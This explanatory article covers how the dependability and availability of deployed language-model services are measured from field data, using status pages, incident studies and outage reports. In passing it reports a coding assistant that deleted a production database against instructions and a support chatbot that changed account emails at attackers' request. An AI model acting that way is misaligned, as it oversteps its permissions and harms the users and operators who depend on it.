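# Measuring the dependability of deployed language-model systems from field data

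## What does it mean for a language-model system to be dependable?

In computer engineering, dependability is a system's ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Engineers developed the idea for systems such as telephone networks, avionics and industrial control, and they have long estimated the dependability of these systems partly from records of how often the service stopped, how often it did the wrong thing and how long repairs took. People now rely in much the same way on services that use language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT. Companies use these models to answer customers, write code and change database entries. How far the older methods apply to these services depends first on which aspect of dependability is meant, because a system can be dependable in one respect but not in another.

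The definition comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues' *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), which grew out of an effort, begun in 1980, to agree on terms. The paper defines trust as accepted dependence, even if the acceptance is unthinking or unwilling. A customer who can reach only a chatbot trusts it in this sense, whatever its quality. The word "justifiably" adds the requirement that somebody have grounds for the trust.

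The same paper gives a second definition as a criterion for deciding whether a particular system is dependable. Under this definition, a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This allows for some failures, since real systems do fail. A system can meet the second definition without meeting the first. For example, an assistant might fail only once in a million conversations while nobody is able to know this.

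There is some dispute about what counts as adequate grounds. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the traditional standard for critical systems as near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Developers arrive at a neural network's behavior through training and experiment, so they cannot get that understanding from its inner workings. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to place little trust in the learned component and to surround it with guards, which are separate, simpler components that check or block what it does. They contrast this with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which seeks confidence in the learned component itself, and they grant that practice falls between the two. Formal proof can provide grounds for some properties, but for much of the rest,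 the available grounds are observations of the system in operation.

### Six attributes

Dependability is an umbrella over several attributes. The definitions below follow Avižienis and colleagues; the failures are those of an imaginary company's customer-support assistant.

| Attribute | Definition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The chat window returns an error all Monday morning. |
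| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | The assistant is up and answering, but gives the wrong deadline for refunds. |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | A customer describes a swollen phone battery, and the assistant recommends charging it overnight. |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations to the system | The assistant changes the contact details on somebody else's account. |
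| Confidentiality | Absence of unauthorized disclosure of information | A customer asks about an invoice and receives another customer's address. |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | Engineers cannot stop the assistant quoting a withdrawn policy without spoiling its other answers. |

In this scheme, security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) extends confidentiality in language-model applications beyond user data to the operator's hidden instructions and credentials, and extends integrity to the documents the system retrieves and the memories it keeps between conversations.

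Reliability and integrity failures both have well-known examples. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot had given inaccurate information about bereavement fares. This was a reliability failure in a service that was running normally. The integrity failure happened at Meta in May 2026. Attackers asked the company's AI support assistant to change the email addresses on other people's Instagram accounts, and it did (The Decoder, *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*). The attackers took over the Obama White House account, among others.

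Reliability and safety are the two attributes people most often confuse. An assistant that handles 9,999 of 10,000 conversations correctly and gives the advice about the swollen battery in the last one is very reliable by the standards of office software, but it is unsafe. One that refuses to discuss anything involving hardware or money harms nobody, but it leaves most customers without the help they came for. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that stopping an agent, a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps, can preserve safety but also prevent the agent from finishing the task. Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that conflict, so designers have to trade one against the other.

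In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed a dozen metrics for agents, two of them about safety. They kept those two out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average. Their title uses "reliability" for the whole family of properties, as writers on AI agents often do, whereas the older literature calls the family "dependability" and uses "reliability" for only one of its attributes.

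### From fault to failure

A fault is a defect that can cause a failure, whether or not anything has triggered it yet. An error is the part of the system's internal state that a fault has made incorrect. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from what it should have been. Suppose the company replaces its returns policy but leaves the old version in the document store that the assistant searches. The old file is a fault that lies dormant until a customer asks about returns. The search step then copies the old text into the model's input, and the system's state now contains an error. The service fails if the assistant quotes the old deadline, but not if a later check detects the old date and removes the text. If a warehouse system acts on the wrong deadline, the assistant's failure is an external fault for that system.

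A fault can be present long before it causes a failure. Futurism, in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (2026), relayed evidence that the weakness in Meta's assistant had existed for several months before the wave of takeovers. Within a single task, an error can also go unnoticed for many steps. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and traced each failure back to the earliest deviation that led to it. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because a language model did the annotation. The study also can't be used to estimate how often runs fail, since it sampled only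 failed runs.

The word "fault" is hard to define precisely. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, observed that programmers identify a fault by the change that made the failures go away, so two teams debugging the same program could list different faults. They preferred to speak of a failure region, the set of inputs that stop failing after a given change. Faults are even harder to identify in language models, because a wrong answer may not come from a faulty line of code, and rewording an instruction, adding a filter or training the model further might each fix it. Failures are easier to count than faults, provided people agree on what counts as a failure.

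### Why software needs probability at all

Hardware wears out, so a component can fail today in circumstances in which it worked yesterday. Software, as Littlewood and Strigini put it in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), is pure design, and its failures come from design mistakes. If a conventional program fails on a particular input, with a particular internal state and timing, it will fail on that combination every time until somebody removes the fault.

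It would seem to follow that probability has no place here. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, answers by separating the fault mechanism from the failure process. The mechanism is deterministic. The process that a user sees is not predictable, because nobody knows which of the untried inputs would fail and nobody knows when one of them will next arrive. The uncertainty lies in the stream of inputs. (For the same reason, customers who send the same bad input will all see the failure, which means that software failures do not behave like separate tosses of a coin.)

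This picture still applies to language models, but three things complicate it. The first is sampling. A model produces text piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a good answer once and a bad one minutes later. Each input therefore has a probability of failing, and one success does not show that it will always succeed. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times and computing (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The value is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 0.64 for one that succeeds nine times in ten. They also mention floating-point arithmetic as a source of variation.

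Conversation history is the second complication, because the model's answer can depend on the customer's earlier messages. For interactive programs, Frankl and colleagues treated the whole sequence of inputs since the last reset as one input. For a chat service, this means judging whole conversations. The method works as long as the system starts afresh each time, so it doesn't work for a system that remembers users between conversations.

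Language-model systems can also lack complete requirements. A reactor protection system has a written specification of when it must act, but nobody has written down everything that makes a reply to an angry customer acceptable. Avižienis and colleagues allowed for services that comply with their specification and still fail because it did not describe what users needed. They called such failures "subjective and disputable". These failures are an awkward special case for conventional software, but they can occur every day in a support assistant.

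### The model and the system around it

Customers use a model as part of a larger system. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, lists the parts of the configuration that an assessment of such a service must cover: the trained weights, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the sampling settings, document retrieval, filters, cached results and the routing that decides which server or model handles a request. Systems that can act also have tools and permissions, and the whole system runs on hardware that can break. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) treats reliability as a systems engineering problem, with faults such as wrong tool calls and drift between versions.

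The distinction matters in practice because failures that appear to come from the model often have another cause. In the Meta case, an ordinary safeguard was missing. According to The Decoder, the interface that the assistant used should have required a confirmation sent to the address already on file before the change was made, but it had no such step. Wang and colleagues found another example in a public collection of failed agent runs. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider had crashed the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled the collection attributed most of these failures to some other agent. The count of 26 comes from a plain text search of the logs, so it does not depend on anyone's judgement.

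Sometimes a system fails even though no part fails by itself. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which each step looks reasonable on its own: a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it.

### Demands, profiles and oracles

To turn any of this into a measurement, an assessor needs three more notions. The first is a demand, which is one unit of use that can succeed or fail. A demand might be a single request, but for a support assistant Zhao uses one conversation about a billing dispute, which ends when the assistant gives an answer, a human takes over, the customer gives up or the conversation reaches a limit on the number of turns. The assessor has to decide in advance how to score each ending. Pan and colleagues would count a handover as reliable behavior when the system detects that it lacks support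 for a conclusion, but a company that bought the assistant to save on staff may disagree.

The operational profile is the probability distribution of demands and conditions that a system meets in use. The idea owes much to *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) by Musa, who wanted developers to focus their effort on the functions people used most. Two groups with different profiles can run identical software and experience different reliability, so no single reliability figure applies to all users. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Users who sent nine easier questions for every harder one would get about 87% right answers, and users with the opposite mix would get about 59%.

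A profile also has to be fine-grained enough to distinguish different wordings of the same request, because the model may handle them differently even though they are one demand to the customer. Zhao describes an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changes of format that preserved meaning shifted the accuracy of one small model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. The model is old and the result is extreme, and the experiment doesn't show how often real users write in the formats that lower accuracy.

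An oracle is the procedure that decides whether a given output was a failure. It may be an automatic check, a human reviewer or another model, and it can miss failures or flag correct outputs as failures. A server crash is usually obvious, but a fluent wrong answer is what Avižienis and colleagues call an unsignaled failure, meaning that the system does not report it. Unless the oracle catches it, it is recorded as a success. Together, a demand, a profile and an oracle let us define the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the next demand drawn from the profile fails.

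### Field data, benchmarks and the search for bugs

Field data are records from real use, such as logs, outage reports, complaints, and incident reports. Most published numbers about language models are instead benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right.

Frankl and colleagues distinguish debug testing from operational testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for faults to remove, and so picks difficult and suspicious cases. In operational testing, the tester draws cases from the distribution expected in use and records any failures. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, where the instructor repeats the maneuvers the pupil gets wrong, and operational testing to the driving test, which is meant to resemble ordinary driving. The pupil's failure rate during lessons would be a poor guide to how they will drive later.

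A team can fix many faults without making failures much rarer for users, as IBM data showed in the 1980s. Edward Adams sorted the faults in nine large software products by how often each would cause a failure. According to the figures Littlewood reproduces, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

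Most challenge benchmarks are closer to debug testing. Their designers choose hard tasks to separate models from one another, and the mix of tasks may not match anyone's actual use. The scores are still useful for comparing capability, but they can rise faster than other properties improve. When Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that about two years of rising accuracy had brought only small gains in consistency, robustness and the ability to signal likely failure. That study, published in February 2026, was also a benchmark study, so it cannot give a failure rate for any deployed service. An assessor can relate test results to use by testing failure-prone cases more often than they occur and then reweighting the results to match the operational profile. This requires knowing the profile, and reweighting cannot make up for kinds of demand that the tests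 left out.

Field data reflect a system's real usage profile, which is one reason a background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) calls service in the field the very best "testing" information. The paper adds that this information is often extensive and is free apart from the cost of collecting it. It also says the population under study must include infrequent and exceptional cases as well as common ones, but a few months of logs may contain hardly any of the rare cases.

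The records also have gaps. Users who complain are not a random sample of users whom the service failed, and privacy rules limit what an operator may keep or look at. Public incident reports usually lack a denominator. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The incident proves that such a failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens would require knowing how many comparable sessions ended without one. Pan and colleagues met the same problem throughout their material, so they use incident reports only to classify causes, not to compute rates.

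## How available are language-model services, and how is that measured?

Availability is the easiest attribute to measure from field data, because time can serve as the denominator that most incident reports lack. A company that knows when its service stopped and came back can compute the share of a month or quarter during which the service was up, which engineers call time-based availability. A service that was down for 7.2 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month had an availability of 99%.

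The same 99% could come from one seven-hour outage or about two hundred two-minute outages, so engineers also report the mean time between failures and the mean time to resolve one. If they measure the time between failures from the start of one to the start of the next, availability equals 1 − (mean time to resolve ÷ mean time between failures). A service that fails every 100 hours and takes an hour to recover is therefore available 99% of the time. Of the published measures, time to resolve comes closest to measuring maintainability, but it covers only outages and omits slower repairs, such as getting an assistant to stop quoting a withdrawn policy.

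### Minutes or requests

Availability can also be measured by counting requests. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a study of Microsoft's own model-serving platform, divides successful requests by valid requests, where "valid" excludes problems on the client's side. The result can differ a good deal from time-based availability. Suppose a service receives a million requests in a day and is down for one hour. Its time-based availability is 95.8% whenever the outage occurs. Its request-based availability is 92% if the outage comes in mid-morning and 80,000 requests fail, but 99% if it comes at 3 a.m. and 10,000 fail.

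The share of valid requests that fail is close to a probability of failure on demand (PFD), with an error code used to identify failures. Error codes miss fluent wrong answers, which the next section covers. Counting requests can also inflate the number of failures, because a program that automatically resends a failed request every few seconds can add dozens of failures for what its user regards as one.

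Measuring availability also requires deciding which requests were valid. In HTTP, the protocol behind most web services, codes in the 400s nominally mean that the client made a mistake, and codes in the 500s mean that the server failed. But some of the timeouts at Microsoft, which carry code 408, occurred because the front end stopped waiting for a request that the machines behind it later completed. Sudden surges of traffic produced code 429, "too many requests". Excluding every 400-range code as a client error would discard the characteristic error of 26 of the 156 severe incidents in the Microsoft study.

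### From outage minutes to a percentage

Most published figures are time-based and come from the providers' status pages. Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components* gives the formula built into its status-page software:

availability = 1 − (major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes) ÷ minutes in the period

A major outage affects everyone who uses a component, and a partial outage affects some of them. On a day with 30 minutes of major outage and 100 minutes of partial outage, the scaled downtime is 30 + 0.3 × 100 = 60 minutes out of 1,440, so availability is 95.8%. With no other outages in a 90-day period, availability for the period is 99.95%.

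The weight of 0.3 is a convention that Atlassian applies to all its customers and doesn't let them change, so a partial outage that affects 2% of users lowers reported uptime as much as an equally long one that affects 90%. GitHub, the code-hosting company, uses the same weights and says they follow industry standards. The company incident.io, in *Status Pages*, instead counts every minute of partial outage in full, which would put uptime for the day above at 91.0%.

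The two methods also differ on groups of components. Atlassian averages uptime across a group's components, while incident.io counts a group as up only when all its components are up. If one of twelve components fails completely for an hour, Atlassian's method records the equivalent of five minutes of downtime for the group, and incident.io's records sixty.

### Eight services up to August 2024

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to follow outages of language-model services over a long period. It uses everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published on their status pages up to August 31, 2024, covering eight services. The records start between February 2021, for OpenAI's API (the interface that other companies' programs use to reach its models), and October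 2023, for Character.AI.

Providers report an incident in up to five stages: investigating, identified, monitoring (a fix is in place and engineers are watching it), resolved, and postmortem (a written account of the cause). Chu and colleagues illustrate the stages with a major ChatGPT outage on April 10, 2024. User complaints started to climb at about 17:30. OpenAI began investigating at 17:56, identified the cause at 20:39, had a fix in place ten minutes later and declared the incident resolved at 20:56. The official time to resolve was three hours, nearly all of it spent on diagnosis. This figure excludes the roughly 25 minutes between the rise in complaints and the start of the investigation.

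OpenAI published a postmortem for that outage a week later, but only 33 of the 537 reports that Chu and colleagues analyzed (about 6%) came with one. For most outages, then, people outside the company cannot learn the cause from the public record.

| Service | Median time to resolve (hours) | Mean time to resolve (hours) | Median time between failures (days) | Mean availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
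| OpenAI API | 1.23 | 2.56 | 1.99 | 99.82% |
| ChatGPT | 1.32 | 3.64 | 2.04 | 99.66% |
| DALL·E (images) | 1.02 | 3.03 | 4.63 | 99.78% |
| OpenAI Playground | 1.09 | 2.95 | 16.80 | 99.94% |
| Anthropic API | 0.77 | 2.81 | 2.09 | 99.92% |
| Claude | 0.93 | 3.16 | 1.74 | 99.84% |
| Anthropic Console | 0.93 | 2.05 | 1.90 | 99.89% |
| Character.AI | 1.00 | 3.95 | 3.94 | 99.59% |

The means are two to four times the medians because a few incidents were very long. Between 6% and 8% of each company's incidents lasted more than a day.

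The columns in the table do not satisfy the simple formula. ChatGPT's mean time between failures of 4.01 days and mean time to resolve of 3.64 hours imply an availability of about 96%, well below the 99.66% in the table. The gap arises partly because "failure" here means any reported incident, and ChatGPT had 157 incidents but only 70 outages. An incident also stays open while engineers watch a fix that may already be working, and for most of the eight services this checking was more than half of the time to resolve. The discount on partial outages explains some of the remaining gap. Without it, ChatGPT's downtime rises from 2,744 to 5,185 minutes and its availability falls to 99.36%. Claude's downtime triples, because 28 of its 30 outages were partial, and its availability falls to 99.50%.

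Average availability is also a poor guide to a particular day or task. ChatGPT had some outage on about one day in nine, and its availability on the worst day was 77%. The average of 99.66% is a fair first guess at the chance that the service will be up for a short request sent at a random moment. But an agent that works for eight hours needs the service to stay up throughout. With 70 outages in 565 days, or about one every eight days, an outage would begin during roughly 4% of such runs. This is about twelve times the 0.34% implied by the average, though the estimate is rough because a partial outage may not affect a given run and a well-built agent can wait and resume.

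Outages also cluster in time. Chu and colleagues measured the autocorrelation of incident counts, which is how well the count in one period predicts the count in later periods. For OpenAI, the correlation was significant at gaps of up to three months in monthly counts and twelve weeks in weekly counts, compared with one month and seven weeks for Anthropic. Both companies also showed a weekly cycle, with more incidents on weekdays. Incidents at all three providers peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time.

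Some of the long-range correlation may reflect growth, because ChatGPT's incidents became more frequent over the period. The gaps between incidents also suggest clustering, though. The median gap was 2.0 days, compared with about 2.8 days if incidents had arrived at random at a steady rate. If outages concentrate in working hours, when people presumably send the most requests, a time-based availability percentage will usually be higher than a request-based one for the same service.

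### 156 severe incidents at Microsoft

Status pages give little information about causes, so the study by Ranganathan and colleagues is valuable because it used internal records. They reviewed all 156 incidents from April to June 2025 in the two severity classes that indicate an impact on customers, and assigned each to one of four causes.

| Cause | Incidents | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the software that runs the model) | 94 (60%) | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes |
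| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Misconfigured deployment templates, bad machines |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Missing or wrong request headers |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Faulty rollouts, misconfigured alerts |

When the engineers relabelled a sample of 31 incidents, the new labels matched the original ones about 90% of the time. If an incident had several causes, the engineers used the one mentioned first in its summary, so the share of incidents attributed to each cause depends somewhat on how people write summaries.

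In 115 incidents (74%), the symptom was code 500, a generic internal server error. Ranganathan and colleagues take this as a sign of gaps in monitoring, because the system kept sending requests to engines that could not serve them. Another 10% of incidents were timeouts, and 9% were code 503, "service unavailable". Automatic monitoring caught 74% of the incidents before a customer reported them.

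Almost half of the incidents (75) needed no action beyond monitoring, and 44 needed an urgent change to code or configuration. A quarter of the severe incidents took more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation in April, and more than about 49 hours in May. At OpenAI, according to Chu and colleagues, 74% of incidents were over within three hours. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Ranganathan and colleagues looked only at severe incidents and measured from onset, while status-page durations start at the first announcement. Also, 96% of the Microsoft incidents affected a single endpoint, which is one address serving one deployed model, and a fault of that size may never appear on a public status page. Still, a tenfold difference is a reason not to treat the one-hour medians from public status pages as typical of all incidents.

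The study omits traffic totals for confidentiality, so it can't give an overall availability figure. Its one request-based measurement is the share of one customer's requests that timed out, which fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March, after engineers changed how the system handled long-running requests. Timeouts alone therefore limited that customer's request-based availability to about 97% in February.

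### The figures for 2026

Providers' own pages remain the main public source on availability. On March 26, OpenAI's page showed 99.91% availability for ChatGPT and 99.99% for its APIs over the period from December 2025 to March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reported about 99.05% for Anthropic's API over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and called this substandard for enterprise use. Anthropic's own page showed a similar figure on June 10 (Anthropic, 2026) and a better one on August 26 (Anthropic, 2026). On September 4, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* (2026) took its percentages from both companies' pages.

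| Read on | ChatGPT | OpenAI APIs | claude.ai | Claude API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | 99.91% | 99.99% | | |
| Late April | | | | 99.05% |
| June 10 | | | 98.82% | 99.17% |
| August 26 | | | 99.36% | 99.46% |
| September 4 | 99.64% | 99.94% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Over 90 days, availability of 98.82% is about 25 hours of downtime, and 99.64% is just under eight. The June and August readings for Claude overlap by only 13 days, so they cover nearly separate periods, and availability rose between them. Even the higher reading is below the 99.84% that Chu and colleagues found for Claude up to August 2024.

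The March figure for ChatGPT, 99.91%, conflicts with another reading of the same page. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Grow fast and overload things* (March 7, 2026) gives ChatGPT's uptime as 98.86%. Over 90 days, that would be almost 25 hours of downtime, compared with two hours at 99.91%. The lower figure is unlikely to be a misread digit, because the post also says that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was the only OpenAI or Anthropic service to reach 99.9%. On March 26, every group of services on OpenAI's page was above that level.

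The passage of time is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The 90-day windows ending on March 7 and March 26 share 71 days, so nearly 23 hours of ChatGPT downtime would have had to fall in the 19 days of December that dropped out. The other services would also have needed unusually high downtime that December. OpenAI could instead have corrected its records, since software such as Atlassian's lets a provider edit past downtime, or it could have changed its method. The earlier downtime figure is about 12 or 13 times the later one, and OpenAI listed 12 components under ChatGPT. If most outages hit one component at a time, switching from counting each outage in full to averaging across components could account for a drop of about that size. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed any of these explanations, so ChatGPT's downtime that winter could be put at either two hours or a full day.

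Surfing Complexity argues that the services struggle because demand has grown faster than providers could predict, and providers can't always buy more chips because they are scarce and expensive. The Microsoft incidents fit this account, as timeouts and exhausted resources were the two largest kinds of engine failure. The working-hours peak fits too, but it could also come from faulty updates, since engineers make most of their changes during working hours.

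### What an uptime figure leaves out

Status pages use the label "degraded performance" for a service that is slow or unreliable but not down. Atlassian, GitHub and incident.io all count time under this label as uptime, so reported uptime depends heavily on which label an operator picks. OpenAI's *Users May Experience Issues Accessing ChatGPT* (2026), an incident notice from May 29, listed 11 affected components, including login and conversations, but labelled the event "degraded performance", so none of these three formulas would count it as downtime.

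Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI's page showed 100% availability for Codex, the company's coding agent, over the 90 days to September 4. On July 24, OpenAI posted *Elevated Errors in Codex Review* (2026), a notice labeled "degraded." The next day, according to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI flagged four Codex components in an outage that also hit ChatGPT and the APIs. Another incident hit four Codex components on September 3, and a spokesperson said that a routing error had made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable for some users. The 100% figure therefore cannot mean that Codex worked for everyone throughout the period. These events most likely carried labels that don't count as downtime, but OpenAI's page doesn't give the formula behind its percentages.

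Operators measure how slowly their services respond. Ranganathan and colleagues tracked the time to first token, the delay before the first piece of a reply appears, and found that its 75th percentile rose from 0.21 to 0.27 seconds between April and May 2025. A status page could report such delays alongside outages.

A single percentage also averages over customers whose experiences differed. OpenAI warns on its page that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and error types. In March 2025, the warning listed the tiers as pay-as-you-go, Scale Tier and reserved capacity, but OpenAI doesn't publish separate figures for each tier. Outages can also differ by model. In an incident that Anthropic logged as starting at 15:08 UTC on June 5, 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered after 17 minutes and Opus 4.5 after 2 hours and 21 minutes, so one API customer could have had an outage about eight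 times as long as another's.

Sometimes the model works but a component around it fails. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic (2026) logged a failure of the connector that lets Claude read Microsoft 365 mail and calendars. An incident at Microsoft caused the failure, which lasted more than 24 hours. It overlapped with a wider incident in which scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late and the system skipped some of them. A person chatting with Claude on the first afternoon might have noticed nothing, while an agent assigned to sort a Microsoft inbox could not do its job.

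Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are subject to the operators' bias, because all the data are self-reported. They also cite earlier work suggesting that operators do report the failures most visible to users, since users would expose them on social media anyway. This gives some assurance that large outages are reported, but much less about the accuracy of start times and labels or the reporting of small incidents, on which the percentages also depend.

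### Counting complaints

Outage trackers provide data that the providers don't control. The best known, Downdetector, collects problem reports from users. Its owner, Ookla, analyzed 471 days of American reports up to April 16, 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla: AI platform reliability decreases as outages surge* (2026). Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. It found six such days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in the first quarter of 2025, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, and ChatGPT for two.

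These counts depend on the number of users as well as the number of outages. According to Notebookcheck, user reports during the September 3 failures peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude. ChatGPT has many more users, so this difference doesn't mean its outage was 25 times worse.

Dividing by a service's own median corrects for its size but not for its growth. Suppose a service has a median of 100 reports a day over the whole period, and its users multiply until an ordinary day brings 400. At the start, a day needs ten times the normal number of reports to pass the threshold of 1,000, but by the end it needs only two and a half times. Claude was growing in this way, with three times as many reports on an average day in March 2026 as in February. Anthropic's own percentages for the spring confirm that Claude had a lot of downtime, so the direction of Ookla's finding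 is probably right. The size of the jump from six to 51 is much less informative, and it can't be converted into hours of downtime.

Users also misjudge what has broken. Early on December 1, 2026, OpenAI had a problem with the dashboards on which API customers check their usage, while the models kept working. Yet more than 80% of the Downdetector reports at the time concerned ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* (2026). ChatGPT did fail later that day, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT was down* (2026) recorded a peak of over 1,400 reports against a baseline of 26.

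Investigators can use a spike in complaints to decide when and where to look for a failure. A spike can come before the official notice, as it did on September 3, but it can't establish whether a service failed. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* (2026) describes users reporting trouble with OpenAI's services for hours on November 16 while the company's status page listed no incident. OpenAI may have missed or left out a real failure of some features, or the complaints may have had several unrelated causes. Only someone with access to the server logs, which OpenAI holds, could determine which explanation is correct.

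### Outages that hit several services at once

A second service from the same company helps little as a fallback for a customer who can't tolerate an outage. Chu and colleagues found that when one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day between 81% and 96% of the time, and that 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three. OpenAI separated its services better, with 58% of its incidents affecting only one and 8% affecting all four. Services from one company tend to share parts such as the login system. On August 16, 2026, for example, a sign-in problem affected claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork together.

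Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different companies and suggested using one provider as a backup for another. Their data are compatible with independence between the companies, but also with a modest dependence. Claude had outages on 29 days, and ChatGPT also had one on seven of them, or 24%. ChatGPT had outages on 11% of all days, so we would expect about three shared days by chance. Both services fail more on weekdays, which explains part of the excess, and seven days are too few to prove a link. Two outages on the same day may also be hours apart, in which case a backup would have worked.

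On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot of SpaceXAI, were all down at the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called this unusual, though outages of single services are common. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident timelines and found that the three outages overlapped for 93 minutes. Ticong counts OpenAI's outage from 14:43 UTC, but Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI logged the incident at 14:58, and counting from then shortens the overlap to 78 minutes. Gemini had no official outage that day, although some users reported problems.

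Nobody has established a common cause. OpenAI cited a routing error, Anthropic cited infrastructure issues, and SpaceXAI cited an outage at its computing center in Memphis. Many reports blamed a failure in one region of Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region on that day in Azure's public history.

Other outages on record have had shared causes. A fault at Amazon's cloud business on October 20, 2025 led to more than 315,000 US reports on Downdetector, and Ookla says such failures spread to the AI services that run on the cloud. A second provider therefore protects against outages only to the extent that its infrastructure is separate from the first one's, and outsiders can seldom find out whether it is. (A later section covers whether a second model protects against wrong answers.) SpaceXAI also apologized to its "impacted compute partners" for the September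 outage, so other companies were relying on the Memphis site too, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has linked its own outage to it.

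## Can operating records show when an answer was wrong?

When a support assistant gives a customer the wrong refund deadline, the server usually returns code 200, the HTTP code for success. The log shows when the request arrived, which model handled it and how long the reply took, and these entries look the same as they would for a correct answer. Operators can therefore count requests from the log, but not wrong answers. To compute a failure rate, they also need an oracle, a way to decide which replies were wrong. In practice, they rely on complaints, later events such as a reopened ticket, expert reviewers or another model, all of which are sometimes wrong.

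### What Microsoft's monitors missed

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative-AI services, then read the severe ones whose records explained the cause in detail and sorted them by symptom. Degraded performance made up 49.8%, failed deployments 35.7%, and "invalid inference", in which the service returned a bad result without reporting an error, 14.5%. Most of the invalid-inference incidents involved low-quality output. The rest were faults in content filters, which let harmful text through or blocked legitimate requests.

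The 14.5% is a share of severe incidents that somebody noticed and recorded, so it doesn't measure the share of answers that were wrong. A single wrong answer rarely leads to a severe incident, and a drop in quality that nobody notices never enters the database.

People reported 38.3% of incidents of all severities in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Monitors reported the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to immaturity. Almost half of the generative-AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ones built for other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 in other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0% of their reports, compared with 3.8% in other cloud services. Users were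 often the ones who spotted invalid inference.

If immaturity alone explained the gap, it should close as the services age. Automatic monitoring did catch 74% of the severe incidents from spring 2025 that Ranganathan and colleagues reviewed. But 93% of those incidents were server errors or timeouts, which are much easier to detect automatically than wrong answers.

### Three bugs in Claude in August 2025

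Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how a drop in quality can last for weeks while a service keeps answering. On August 5, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts.

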